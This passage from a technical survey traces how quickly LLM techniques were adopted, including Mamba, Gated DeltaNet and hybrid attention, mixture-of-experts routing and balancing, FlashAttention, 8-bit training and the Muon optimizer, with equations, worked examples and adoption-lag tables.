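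In March 2024, three months after the Mamba paper, AI21 Labs released Jamba, which has about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. Jamba was not a leading model. NVIDIA has used Mamba most persistently, from Nemotron-H in April 2025 to the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. In Raschka's gallery, Ultra scores 22.9 on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3, released a month later, scores 43.6. By this standard, Mamba had not reached a leading model after 30 months.

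Gated DeltaNet, published in December 2024, changes how the layer writes to its state. Suppose that the state returns 5 for a certain key and the text now associates that key with 8. Simple linear attention adds the new value to the old one, so the state returns 13. The "delta rule" first reads out the 5 and then writes only the difference of 3. With S for the state, k for the key and v for the new value, the update is

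Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁ + β(v − αSₜ₋₁k)kᵀ

Here α is a gate that fades old content, as the factor a does in Mamba-2, and β sets how strongly the layer corrects the stored value. In the example, α and β are both 1 and the key has length 1.

Alibaba first combined Gated DeltaNet with attention in a side project, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next, in September 2025, using three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. It moved the design into its main series with Qwen3.5 in February 2026, 14 months after the Gated DeltaNet paper. Qwen3.5 stores 30 KiB per token in its attention cache, down from 188 KiB in the Qwen3 flagship. Moonshot AI modified Gated DeltaNet's gate to create Kimi Delta Attention, which it tested in a small model in October 2025 and used in the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026.

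The lag to Qwen3-Next is much longer, at 55 months, if it is counted from February 2021, when Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber applied the delta rule to linear attention.

| Technique | First public description | Use in a large model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 29 |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 |
| RoPE | April 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 12 |
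| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 30 |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Qwen3.5, February 2026 | 14 |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | February 2025 (earlier version) | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 10 |

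### From convergence to diversification

Tan and colleagues at Alibaba listed 59 model releases from 14 families, up to 22 September 2026, and could classify the attention design of 58. A design is hybrid if it mixes different kinds of attention or memory, usually in different layers. Of the classified releases, none of the 6 from 2022–2023 were hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024–2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026.

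This seems to contradict the 53-model table, in which designs had largely converged on RMSNorm, RoPE, SwiGLU and shared keys and values by 2024. Timing explains part of the difference, since the table ends in December 2025 and nearly half of the inventory is from 2026. The inventory also covers only attention, so it can't show whether developers still agree on the rest of the block.

The hybrid label is also broad. It includes Gemma 3, which only alternates sliding-window and full attention, but excludes GLM-5, which uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in every layer. The individual entries allow two narrower counts.

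| Period | Releases | Hybrid | With recurrent layers | Full attention in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| 2026, to September | 27 | 17 | 9 | 5 |

The move away from full attention in every layer is large. Even without Alibaba's Qwen models, the hybrid share rose from 8 of 22 releases in 2024–2025 to 11 of 21 in 2026. Recurrent layers such as Gated DeltaNet have spread much less. They appeared in 24% of all releases in 2024–2025 and 33% in 2026, and six of the nine 2026 releases that use them are Qwen models.

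Some dates in the inventory are doubtful. It dates MiniMax-M2 to May 2026 and MiMo-V2-Flash to January 2026, while Raschka dates them to October and December 2025. Using Raschka's dates changes the hybrid counts to 10 of 27 and 16 of 25, but barely changes the percentages. A bigger limitation is that Tan and colleagues chose the releases by hand, and the inventory has no closed models.

Among 11 of the highest-scoring open-weight models in September 2026, five have recurrent layers, but all 11 keep explicit token retrieval, meaning that at least some layers store separate entries for earlier tokens and can look them up. A recurrent layer's fixed-size state has to compress a long text, so it can lose a name or number needed to answer a later question. Models without any attention exist, such as a 7-billion-parameter descendant of the LSTM from March 2025, but none is among the 11. K2-Horizon,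 which is among them, uses ordinary grouped-query attention in all its layers.

Longer texts are probably the main reason attention diversified after the other parts had settled. Normalizing one token's vector or passing it through a feed-forward layer takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, whereas full attention takes more with every earlier token. In Raschka's gallery, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from April 2024 accepts 8,192 tokens, and many of the large models from 2026 accept about a million. At that length, a cache like that of the largest Llama 2 would take up 344 GB. Kimi K3 needs about 29 GB, despite having 40 times as many parameters.

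Even RoPE is less standard than it was in 2023. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, still call it a core component of modern transformers, but several recent models use it in only some layers. Llama 4, released in April 2025, leaves it out of a quarter of its layers. Kimi K3 has no position encoding in its attention layers, perhaps because its recurrent layers process tokens in order and so already carry information about their positions.

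Developers have moved in different directions. MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of its models in early 2025, returned to full attention with M2 and then adopted its own sparse attention in M3. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from September 2026, uses only grouped-query attention, with a sliding window in six of every seven layers. It scores 46.3 on the Intelligence Index, above Kimi K3, so a leading open-weight model can still do without Mamba, Gated DeltaNet or latent attention.

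## Mixture-of-experts: a slow adoption

Developers still disagree about attention, but most of the largest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 use a mixture-of-experts design for the other half of the transformer block, the feed-forward layer. A dense model sends every token through the same feed-forward network. In a mixture-of-experts model, also called a sparse model, a router sends each token to a few of many such networks, called experts. Google researchers published the modern mixture-of-experts layer in January 2017, five months before the transformer. It took about eight years to become standard practice, longer than any technique covered so far.

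### How the layer works

The experts are feed-forward networks with the same layout but different weights. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the k chosen experts

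Suppose there are four experts, k is 2 and the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer runs only the first two experts. Many versions rescale the chosen weights to add up to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. The weights also make the router trainable, because backpropagation can raise or lower the weight of a chosen expert but can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice.

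In each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and a "shared" expert processes every token. A token therefore uses 9 of 257 experts, or 3.5%. It uses a larger share of the whole model, 37 of 671 billion parameters (5.5%), because every token also passes through the attention layers and a few ordinary feed-forward layers. These figures imply that the experts hold about 657 billion parameters and everything else about 14 billion, since 14 + 0.035 × 657 ≈ 37. At six operations per parameter, training takes about 222 billion operations per token, compared with 4 trillion for a dense model of the same total size.

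### From 2017 to 2026

Mixtures of experts date back to 1991, when each expert was a complete model. In 2013 David Eigen and two colleagues turned the mixture into a layer within a deeper network, but all the experts still ran on every input, so this saved no computation. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) put such a layer between two LSTM layers and ran only a few experts on each input. Trained on 100 billion words of news, a version with 65,536 experts had 39% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than an ordinary network with the same computation per word. On Google's English-to-French data, another version beat the system that Google Translate had just adopted by 1 BLEU point, after a sixth of the training time.

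Little followed for three years. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) calls research in that period "relatively dormant" because the field had turned to the transformer. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) put experts into a transformer with 600 billion parameters that translated 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores. The best dense model in the paper, with 2.3 billion parameters, needed six weeks on the same number of cores and improved translation by less than half as much.

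*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, January 2021) described a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, December 2021) described one that beat GPT-3's average score on 29 language tasks using about a third of the training energy. GLaM used about half as much computation per token as GPT-3, so part of the energy saving probably came from newer chips.

| Model | Date | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Months since January 2017 |
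|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 | 1.5 | 41 |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1,600 | 1.5 | 48 |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1,200 | 97 | 59 |
| Mixtral | December 2023 | 47 | 13 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 | 17 | 99 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 102 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 | 5 | 103 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 | 40 | 109 |

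GLaM is the best candidate for the first large use of mixture-of-experts in a general language model, which makes the lag from the 2017 paper 59 months. For translation the lag is zero, because the network in that paper was the largest of its day and set translation records. Among closed models, press reports said GPT-4 used mixture-of-experts, and Google disclosed its use in Gemini 1.5.

The 53-model table lists mixture-of-experts in none of its 20 models from before 2024, 2 of 18 from 2024 and 9 of 15 from 2025. It omits GShard, Switch and GLaM, but adding them would not change when the share passed half. In September 2025, *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) called mixture-of-experts a mainstream framework for industrial language models.

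### Keeping every expert busy

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, because an expert that starts slightly ahead gets more tokens, learns faster and then gets even more. In a test by Shazeer and colleagues with 256 experts, the busiest one received 17.8 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8. Adding two penalties for imbalance to the training loss reduced the busiest expert's load to 1.14 times the average and perplexity to 35.6.

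Later Google models combined the penalties into one. Fedus and colleagues write the Switch Transformer's version as

Balancing loss = α N Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert, and α is 0.01. With four experts, N Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1 when routing is even and about 4 when the router sends every token to one expert with near certainty. Backpropagation can't change fᵢ directly, but it can lower Pᵢ for the experts with the highest fᵢ.

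The drawback is that this penalty also moves tokens away from the experts best suited to them. DeepSeek V3 does most of its balancing with a bias b for each expert, which affects only the selection:

Choose the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ

gᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ, where the sum runs over the chosen experts

Here, s is the router's score and g is the weight on the expert's output. During training, software raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones. Suppose k is 2, three experts score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the first is overloaded. Biases of −0.2, 0 and 0.1 change the selection scores to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so the token goes to the second and third experts. Their weights still come from their original scores of 0.5 and 0.4, which normalize to 0.56 and 0.44.

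Even with balancing, some experts get too many tokens. Google's software reserved a fixed amount of space for each expert, such as room for 40 tokens when an even split would be 32. Tokens beyond that limit skipped the layer and continued along the residual connection. In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) found that skipping 10% to 15% of tokens during fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a specific task, hardly affected the results.

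### Moving tokens between chips

GPUs and TPUs need large batches to work efficiently, and routing splits each batch among the experts. If a chip processes 1,024 tokens and each goes to 2 of 64 experts, an expert gets only about 32 tokens. Shazeer and colleagues pooled the batches of all chips, so that with 64 chips each expert would get about 2,048. Tokens then had to travel to the chips holding their experts and back. Wide experts made this worthwhile, because they did thousands of operations for each number sent over the network.

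Lepikhin and colleagues wrote that TensorFlow and PyTorch users had to program the communication between chips largely by hand and revise it whenever they changed the model. They extended Google's compiler so that a developer could write the model as if for one huge device and mark how to divide a few key arrays. The compiler then added the communication and produced a single program for all the chips. The Switch Transformer reduced the amount of communication by sending each token to one expert instead of two. Outside Google, the DeepSpeed-MoE library made serving sparse models much faster in 2022.

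### Unstable training

Large sparse models often diverged during training, meaning their loss shot up. Rounding was one likely cause. The 16-bit number format bfloat16 keeps so few digits that it rounds 128.5 to 128. In an example from Zoph and colleagues, a softmax over ten scores of 128 and one of 128.5 should give the highest score a probability of 0.142, but rounding reduces it to 0.091.

Lepikhin and colleagues used 32-bit numbers throughout, which slowed training. The Switch Transformer used them only in the router, which made a small version train 20% faster with no loss of quality. A larger version with more computation per token still diverged at times. Du and colleagues had to restart GLaM from saved copies when its loss jumped.

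Zoph and colleagues added a penalty called the router z-loss:

z-loss = the average over all tokens of (log Σ exp(hⱼ))², where hⱼ is the router's score for expert j

The z-loss keeps the router's scores small, which reduces rounding errors. All three runs with the z-loss were stable, compared with four of six without it, and it also slightly improved predictions. At the latter rate, three runs without the z-loss would all be stable about 30% of the time, so this test alone is weak evidence. But the z-loss also worked in the final model, which had 269 billion parameters, and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) still describes it as a remedy for unstable routers.

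Removing the gated activation or RMSNorm's learned scales also made all three runs stable, but it made predictions clearly worse. Two of the improvements developers were adopting at the time therefore made sparse models harder to train.

### Fine-tuning and memory

In 2021, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model on labelled examples of each task, which often worked poorly with sparse models. The 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer scored 87.7 on SQuAD, a reading test, while a version with a quarter of the parameters but roughly ten times the computation per token scored 89.6.

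Zoph and colleagues traced much of the problem to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. On a task with 250 examples, their sparse model did worse than a dense one that used the same computation, but on a task with over 100,000 it did clearly better. They used fewer and larger experts than the biggest Switch model, and found that sparse models needed smaller batches and larger training steps. Their final model scored 91.2 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, beating the previous record of 90.9. Fine-tuning also became less important as developers began putting a few examples in the prompt instead, which is mainly how Du and colleagues tested GLaM.

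The memory problem has no comparable fix. All the experts have to be available because any token may need any of them. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V3 takes up 671 GB, slightly more than eight 80 GB GPUs can hold. Fedus and colleagues tried distilling sparse models into small dense ones, but the dense models kept only about 30% of the sparse models' gain in quality.

In their 2022 review, Fedus and colleagues recommended sparse models for services that run on many machines and handle many requests, and dense models when memory is limited. Large AI services fit the first description well. Newer results also weaken the case for dense models when memory is limited. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) cites scaling laws (formulas that predict loss from model size and training data) in which sparse models can outperform dense ones that need the same memory.

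Google's Gemma 4 models, from April 2026, allow a rough comparison of sparse and dense models. In Raschka's gallery, the sparse version has 25 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active, and scores 13.1 on the Intelligence Index. The dense version has 31 billion, all active, and scores 13.9. The sparse version scores nearly as high with about an eighth of the active parameters and less memory for its weights, although the two may also differ in training.

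### What the delay measures

In 2021, Fedus and colleagues attributed the limited use of sparse models to the "massive success of scaling dense models", which suited existing hardware, and to the complexity, training difficulties and communication overhead of sparse ones. This explanation fits the period from 2017 to 2022 well. The basic idea was already mature, since the 2017 equation for the layer's output is essentially the one used today. Researchers spent those five years mainly improving the balancing losses, number formats, compilers and training settings around it.

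A shortage of training text explains the slow adoption of mixture-of-experts better than the small size of models at the time. On about a billion words, Shazeer and colleagues saw little further gain beyond a billion parameters in the expert layer, but on 100 billion words the gains continued up to 68 billion parameters. Small models also benefited from the technique. With 64 experts, a Switch Transformer matched a 223-million-parameter dense model in a seventh of the training time, and even two experts helped.

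Small models, however, hid the problems. Zoph and colleagues note that they rarely diverge during training, and that some of their findings from small models disappeared or reversed in larger ones. For example, sending each token to one expert had seemed best in the Switch tests, but sending it to two was slightly better in runs with about eight times as much training computation. A small team could measure the benefits of experts on a modest budget, but only a few companies could afford the large runs needed to find and fix the problems.

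By February 2022, published remedies existed for every obstacle except memory, yet Mixtral came out 22 months later and DeepSeek V3 came out 34 months later. One possible reason for the delay is a forecast that the benefit of adding experts would fade. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) found that experts helped at every model size tested, but helped larger models less. Extending the trend implied no benefit beyond about 900 billion parameters, not counting those in the extra experts. The researchers nevertheless hoped that their results would speed up adoption.

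Fedus and colleagues point out in their review that all the models in that study trained on only 130 billion tokens, while DeepMind's dense Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion the same year. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of training text and the size of the experts, and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with model size and training budget. It also found that making each expert as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer, then the common choice, was almost never best. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that studies of models with more than 50 billion parameters support this more favourable view.

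It is unclear how much the 2022 forecast influenced developers. A lack of software can't fully explain the delay, because Google had its own compiler, chips and experienced researchers, and still released the dense PaLM four months after GLaM. After fine-tuning, the sparse model of Zoph and colleagues beat PaLM on SuperGLUE with about a twentieth of the pretraining computation. This comparison is narrow, but it suggests that by 2022 the remaining delay had more to do with developers' confidence in sparse models and the memory needed to serve them than with whether they worked.

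## Faster training: FlashAttention, low-precision arithmetic and the Muon optimizer

Google's caution about sparse models suggests that developers avoid anything that might spoil an expensive training run. Three ways of making training cheaper help test this idea because their risks differ so much. FlashAttention does the same calculation as standard attention in a different order, while 8-bit arithmetic makes training calculations less precise. Muon replaces the rule that adjusts the weights, so training produces a different model.

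### FlashAttention

A GPU has a large, slow main memory and a small, fast one on the chip. NVIDIA's A100, a common data-center GPU in 2022, reads its 40 or 80 GB of main memory at 1.5 to 2 TB per second. Its on-chip memory is about ten times faster but holds about 20 MB in total.

Standard attention code computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the scores to main memory. It reads them back for the softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads those again to multiply them by the values. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the scores of a single head would take up 20 GB at two bytes each. The chip therefore spends much of its time waiting for data. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *FlashAttention* that many earlier methods approximated attention to reduce the arithmetic, but often ran no faster because they ignored these memory reads and writes.

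FlashAttention never writes the full set of scores to main memory. It loads a block of queries, keys and values onto the chip, computes their scores there, adds the result to the output and discards the scores. Softmax makes this difficult, because each weight depends on the sum over all scores in its row. The solution is to keep a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ. When a new block has maximum m′ and sum ℓ′, the update is

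m_new = max(m, m′)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) ℓ + e^(m′ − m_new) ℓ′

The software rescales the partial output to match. Suppose the first block has scores of 0 and 2, and the second has a single score of 3. After the first block, m is 2 and ℓ is e⁻² + 1, or about 1.135. After the second, m is 3 and ℓ is e⁻¹ × 1.135 + 1, or about 1.418. Processing all three scores at once gives the same sum, so the method is exact apart from rounding.

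Backpropagation uses the attention weights again, and FlashAttention recomputes them instead of storing them. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, this raised the number of arithmetic operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion but cut main-memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB. The running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. An A100 takes at least 20 milliseconds to move 40.3 GB.

Complete training runs sped up less, since attention is only part of the work. On eight A100s, training the same GPT-2 model took 21 days with Hugging Face's code, 11.5 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 6.9 days with FlashAttention, at practically the same perplexity. The gain over NVIDIA's record-setting code for BERT was smaller, from 20.0 to 17.4 minutes, on texts of at most 512 tokens. Longer texts benefit more. A small GPT-2 trained with FlashAttention on 4,096 tokens at a time finished in 3.6 days, while Megatron-LM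 took 4.7 days with 1,024 tokens and reached a worse perplexity.

Dao and colleagues say the two main techniques in FlashAttention, working in blocks and recomputing, were already well established. They also started from existing attention code in an NVIDIA library. Their contribution was to combine the techniques in one fast GPU program, or kernel, which they released with the paper.

LLaMA, published nine months later, in February 2023, was trained with an attention kernel that took its backward pass from FlashAttention. In March, PyTorch (2023) released version 2.0 with a built-in attention function that could run FlashAttention. FlashAttention cut the time per training batch of a small GPT from about 143 to 113 milliseconds, according to PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models with Accelerated Transformers*. FlashAttention-2, from July 2023, divided the work better among the chip's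 processors. Six months later, PyTorch (2024) built it into version 2.2, which roughly doubled the speed of the attention function.

LLaMA may not have been the first large use, since FlashAttention leaves no trace in a model's weights or architecture.

### A new version for each chip

The kernel's speed depends on the details of the chip's design, and Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their code might not carry over to other chips. NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022 and the B200, part of its Blackwell generation, in March 2024. FlashAttention-3, designed for the H100, came out in July 2024, 28 months after the chip's announcement. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues published *FlashAttention-4*, the Blackwell version, in March 2026, 24 months after the B200's announcement. Their code had already been available for about eight months.

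FlashAttention needed significant changes to run well on Blackwell chips. According to the project's blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, the B200 multiplies 16-bit matrices 2.25 times as fast as the H100 but has no more units for computing exponentials and no faster on-chip memory. The exponentials in the softmax therefore became a bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 computes some of them with a polynomial on units that would otherwise be idle, and skips the rescaling step when the running maximum has barely changed. It reaches up to 71% of the chip's peak speed and was up to 1.3 times as fast as the main alternative at the time, a version of NVIDIA's cuDNN library. NVIDIA has since added many of the same ideas to cuDNN, which is now about as fast.

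*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) gained another 7.3% in speed on average. With the masking that language models use, its forward pass was 1.5% slower and its backward pass 8% faster. Four years after the first FlashAttention paper, most of the remaining gains on a given chip seem to be small.

### Eight-bit training

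Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory it takes up and the data that must be moved. GPUs since the H100 can also do about twice as many 8-bit multiplications per second as 16-bit ones. But 8 bits allow only 256 patterns. In September 2022, *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* proposed two 8-bit formats. E4M3 uses four bits for the exponent, which sets a number's size, and three for its digits, while E5M2 uses five and two. The paper recommends E4M3 for weights and for activations, the numbers that layers pass on, and E5M2 for gradients, which need a wider range. Between 16 and 32, E4M3 can represent only every second whole number and E5M2 only every fourth.

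E4M3 also can't represent numbers larger than 448. To avoid overflow, software multiplies a whole array by a scale factor that makes its largest entry fit. A single very large entry then pushes the others toward zero, and any entry below about 1/460,000 of the largest rounds to zero. These errors can build up over weeks of training without immediately stopping the run.

The early methods stored values in higher precision and converted them to 8 bits only for matrix multiplication. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) called any wider use an open question. In November 2023, 14 months after the format proposal, the start-up Inflection AI announced that it had trained its closed model Inflection-2 with 8-bit mixed precision on 5,000 H100s.

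DeepSeek V3 followed in December 2024, after 27 months, and its public description was much more detailed. DeepSeek gave every group of 128 activations and every 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale factor, so an outlier could affect only the values in its own group or block. It kept the most sensitive parts, including attention and the router, in higher precision. Before the main run, it trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss of 16-bit versions.

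The lag is much longer if measured from the first research. *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023) traces 8-bit floating-point training back to 2018, six years before DeepSeek V3. For most of that time, the leading GPUs had no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so developers could gain little from the technique. The H100 was the first NVIDIA data-center GPU to include them.

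Later models use low precision selectively. Moonshot AI stored some less sensitive activations in E4M3 during training to save memory, according to a passage from its report quoted in *Kimi K2.5*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using 4 bits for the expert weights. Post-training simulates this rounding so that the model learns to work with it. On current chips, multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so the main benefit for now is memory. Using 4 bits instead of 8 saves roughly 0.8 TB in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly all of them in experts.

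Researchers are now trying 4-bit precision for pretraining as well. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends it to the optimizer and attention, and *FLAMIA* (2026) offers 8-bit and 4-bit attention kernels for training on Blackwell. Attention is difficult to compute in low precision. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines failures that arise with FlashAttention. The algorithm is mathematically exact, but its results still depend on how the chip rounds.

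### How Muon updates a matrix

AdamW, the standard optimizer for large language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so all parameters get steps of similar size. It does not account for most parameters being part of matrices.

Muon handles each weight matrix as a whole. With G for the gradient, M for its running sum (the momentum), W for the weights and η for the step size, the update is

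Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = UVᵀ, where Mₜ = UΣVᵀ

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηOₜ

The second line uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and lists their strengths in Σ. Muon keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to one, which is what "orthogonalized" means. For example, if M has the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05), it has one direction of strength 10 and another of strength 0.1. On its first step, AdamW would change all four weights by the same amount, which moves them only in the strong direction. Muon's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which moves them equally far in both directions. The hope is that the weak directions contain useful information that AdamW learns slowly.

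An exact decomposition would take too long at every step. Muon instead shrinks M so that no strength exceeds one, then applies a polynomial built from matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. On each strength x, its effect is

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then varies between about 0.7 and 1.1. Five rounds are usually enough. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten rounds gave a more accurate matrix but not a better model.

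### From a speed contest to a trillion parameters

Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, introduced Muon in October 2024 in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the full description published that December, reports that the optimizer improved the contest's speed record by a factor of 1.35. In February 2025, Moonshot AI released Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. The company used Muon again for Kimi K2, released in July, nine months after Jordan's first results.

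The original version of Muon did not scale well. When Liu and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, Muon initially learned faster than AdamW, but some weights kept growing until they could hurt the model. Liu's team fixed this by adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and was already part of AdamW.

They also had to correct the size of the updates. The typical entry of an orthogonalized matrix with A rows and B columns is 1/√max(A, B), so large matrices change too little and small ones too much. In a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384, the typical entry is only 0.008. Their revised rule, with λ for the strength of the decay, is

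Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η(0.2 √max(A, B) Oₜ + λWₜ₋₁)

The factor 0.2 matches the usual size of AdamW's updates, so a developer can try Muon with the step size and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

A third problem appeared at the scale of Kimi K2, where attention scores grew without limit. Moonshot addressed it with QK-Clip. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that when a head's highest score S exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(τ/S). With a threshold of 100 and a score of 400, it halves both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100. Later in the run, the scores settled and the clipping stopped by itself. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens.

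Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 the same month, and DeepSeek used it for the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip, because its new attention design let it normalize the queries and keys directly. DeepSeek still uses AdamW for some parts of the model, including the embeddings and normalization weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds a version of Muon that orthogonalizes each head's query and key weights separately, and notes that work on GLM-5 and Kimi K3 confirmed the advantage of doing so.

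Muon also needed new software. AdamW can update each parameter separately, so every chip can handle its own share, but Muon needs the whole gradient matrix in one place. Moonshot released code that gathers the pieces efficiently. The remaining slowdown is small in large models. When NVIDIA trained Kimi K2's design on 256 GPUs, switching from AdamW to Muon slowed the model's own calculations by about 2%. Muon also stores one running quantity per parameter instead of AdamW's two.

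### Is Muon twice as efficient?

Liu and colleagues estimated that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's training computation to reach the same loss. A smaller study, also titled *Muon* (2025), found 48% to 52%. These figures depend on how well the researchers tuned AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested 11 optimizers, including AdamW, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuning each separately. Changing only the step size in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, so a twofold gain over a poorly tuned baseline can be due entirely to the poor tuning. Against their tuned AdamW, the best optimizers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast at 100 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. When the models trained on at least eight times the usual amount of text for their size, two other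 matrix-based optimizers overtook Muon.

A speedup of 1.1 saves about 9% of the computation, not 48%. If the speedup kept shrinking as models grew, little would be left at a trillion parameters, but the trend was measured only up to 1.2 billion and can't establish that. The follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again measured a speedup of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant that controls the size of the weight matrices directly, instead of using weight decay, achieved 20% to 30%, and its advantage grew with longer training. Muon's advantage may therefore depend as much on the parts added to it, such as the control of weight size, as on the orthogonalization.

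Other tests differ in what they measure. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW did better on language models with equal training time. Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time in those language-model tests. This overhead came from small models and unoptimized code, and NVIDIA's measurements suggest that it largely disappears at scale.

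*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. With enough pretraining text, AdamW models did better than Muon models after fine-tuning, and larger models needed less text per parameter for this to happen. This could affect frontier models, which are large and trained on a great deal of text, but their post-training is much more extensive than ordinary fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over.

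Muon may still have been a good choice for Moonshot and DeepSeek, because saving even 10% of a frontier training run is worth a lot of money. DeepSeek also cites better stability. But stability isn't guaranteed, since *EnergyCal* (2026) still treats loss spikes in sparse models trained with Muon as a problem to solve.

### Risk and the speed of adoption

| Technique | First public description | Use | Months |
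|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | LLaMA (backward pass), February 2023 | 9 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | PyTorch 2.0, March 2023 | 10 |
| 8-bit training | September 2022 (format proposal) | Inflection-2, November 2023 | 14 |
| 8-bit training | September 2022 (format proposal) | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 27 |
| Muon | October 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 | 4 |
| Muon | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 |

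An engineer can test FlashAttention by running the old and new code on the same input and comparing the results. If something goes wrong later, the team can switch back and continue from the last saved copy of the model. Testing 8-bit training takes long comparison runs, like the two DeepSeek did. A new optimizer is even harder to judge. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse near the end of training, so early results are weak evidence of which is better.

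Yet Muon, the riskiest of the three, reached the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 as quickly as FlashAttention reached LLaMA. Moonshot reduced the risk by first trying Muon on a smaller model, Moonlight. Moonlight's training took about 10²³ operations, or 3% of Kimi K2's, by the six-operations rule, counting only active parameters. A company willing to pay for a smaller training run first can adopt a risky technique quickly.

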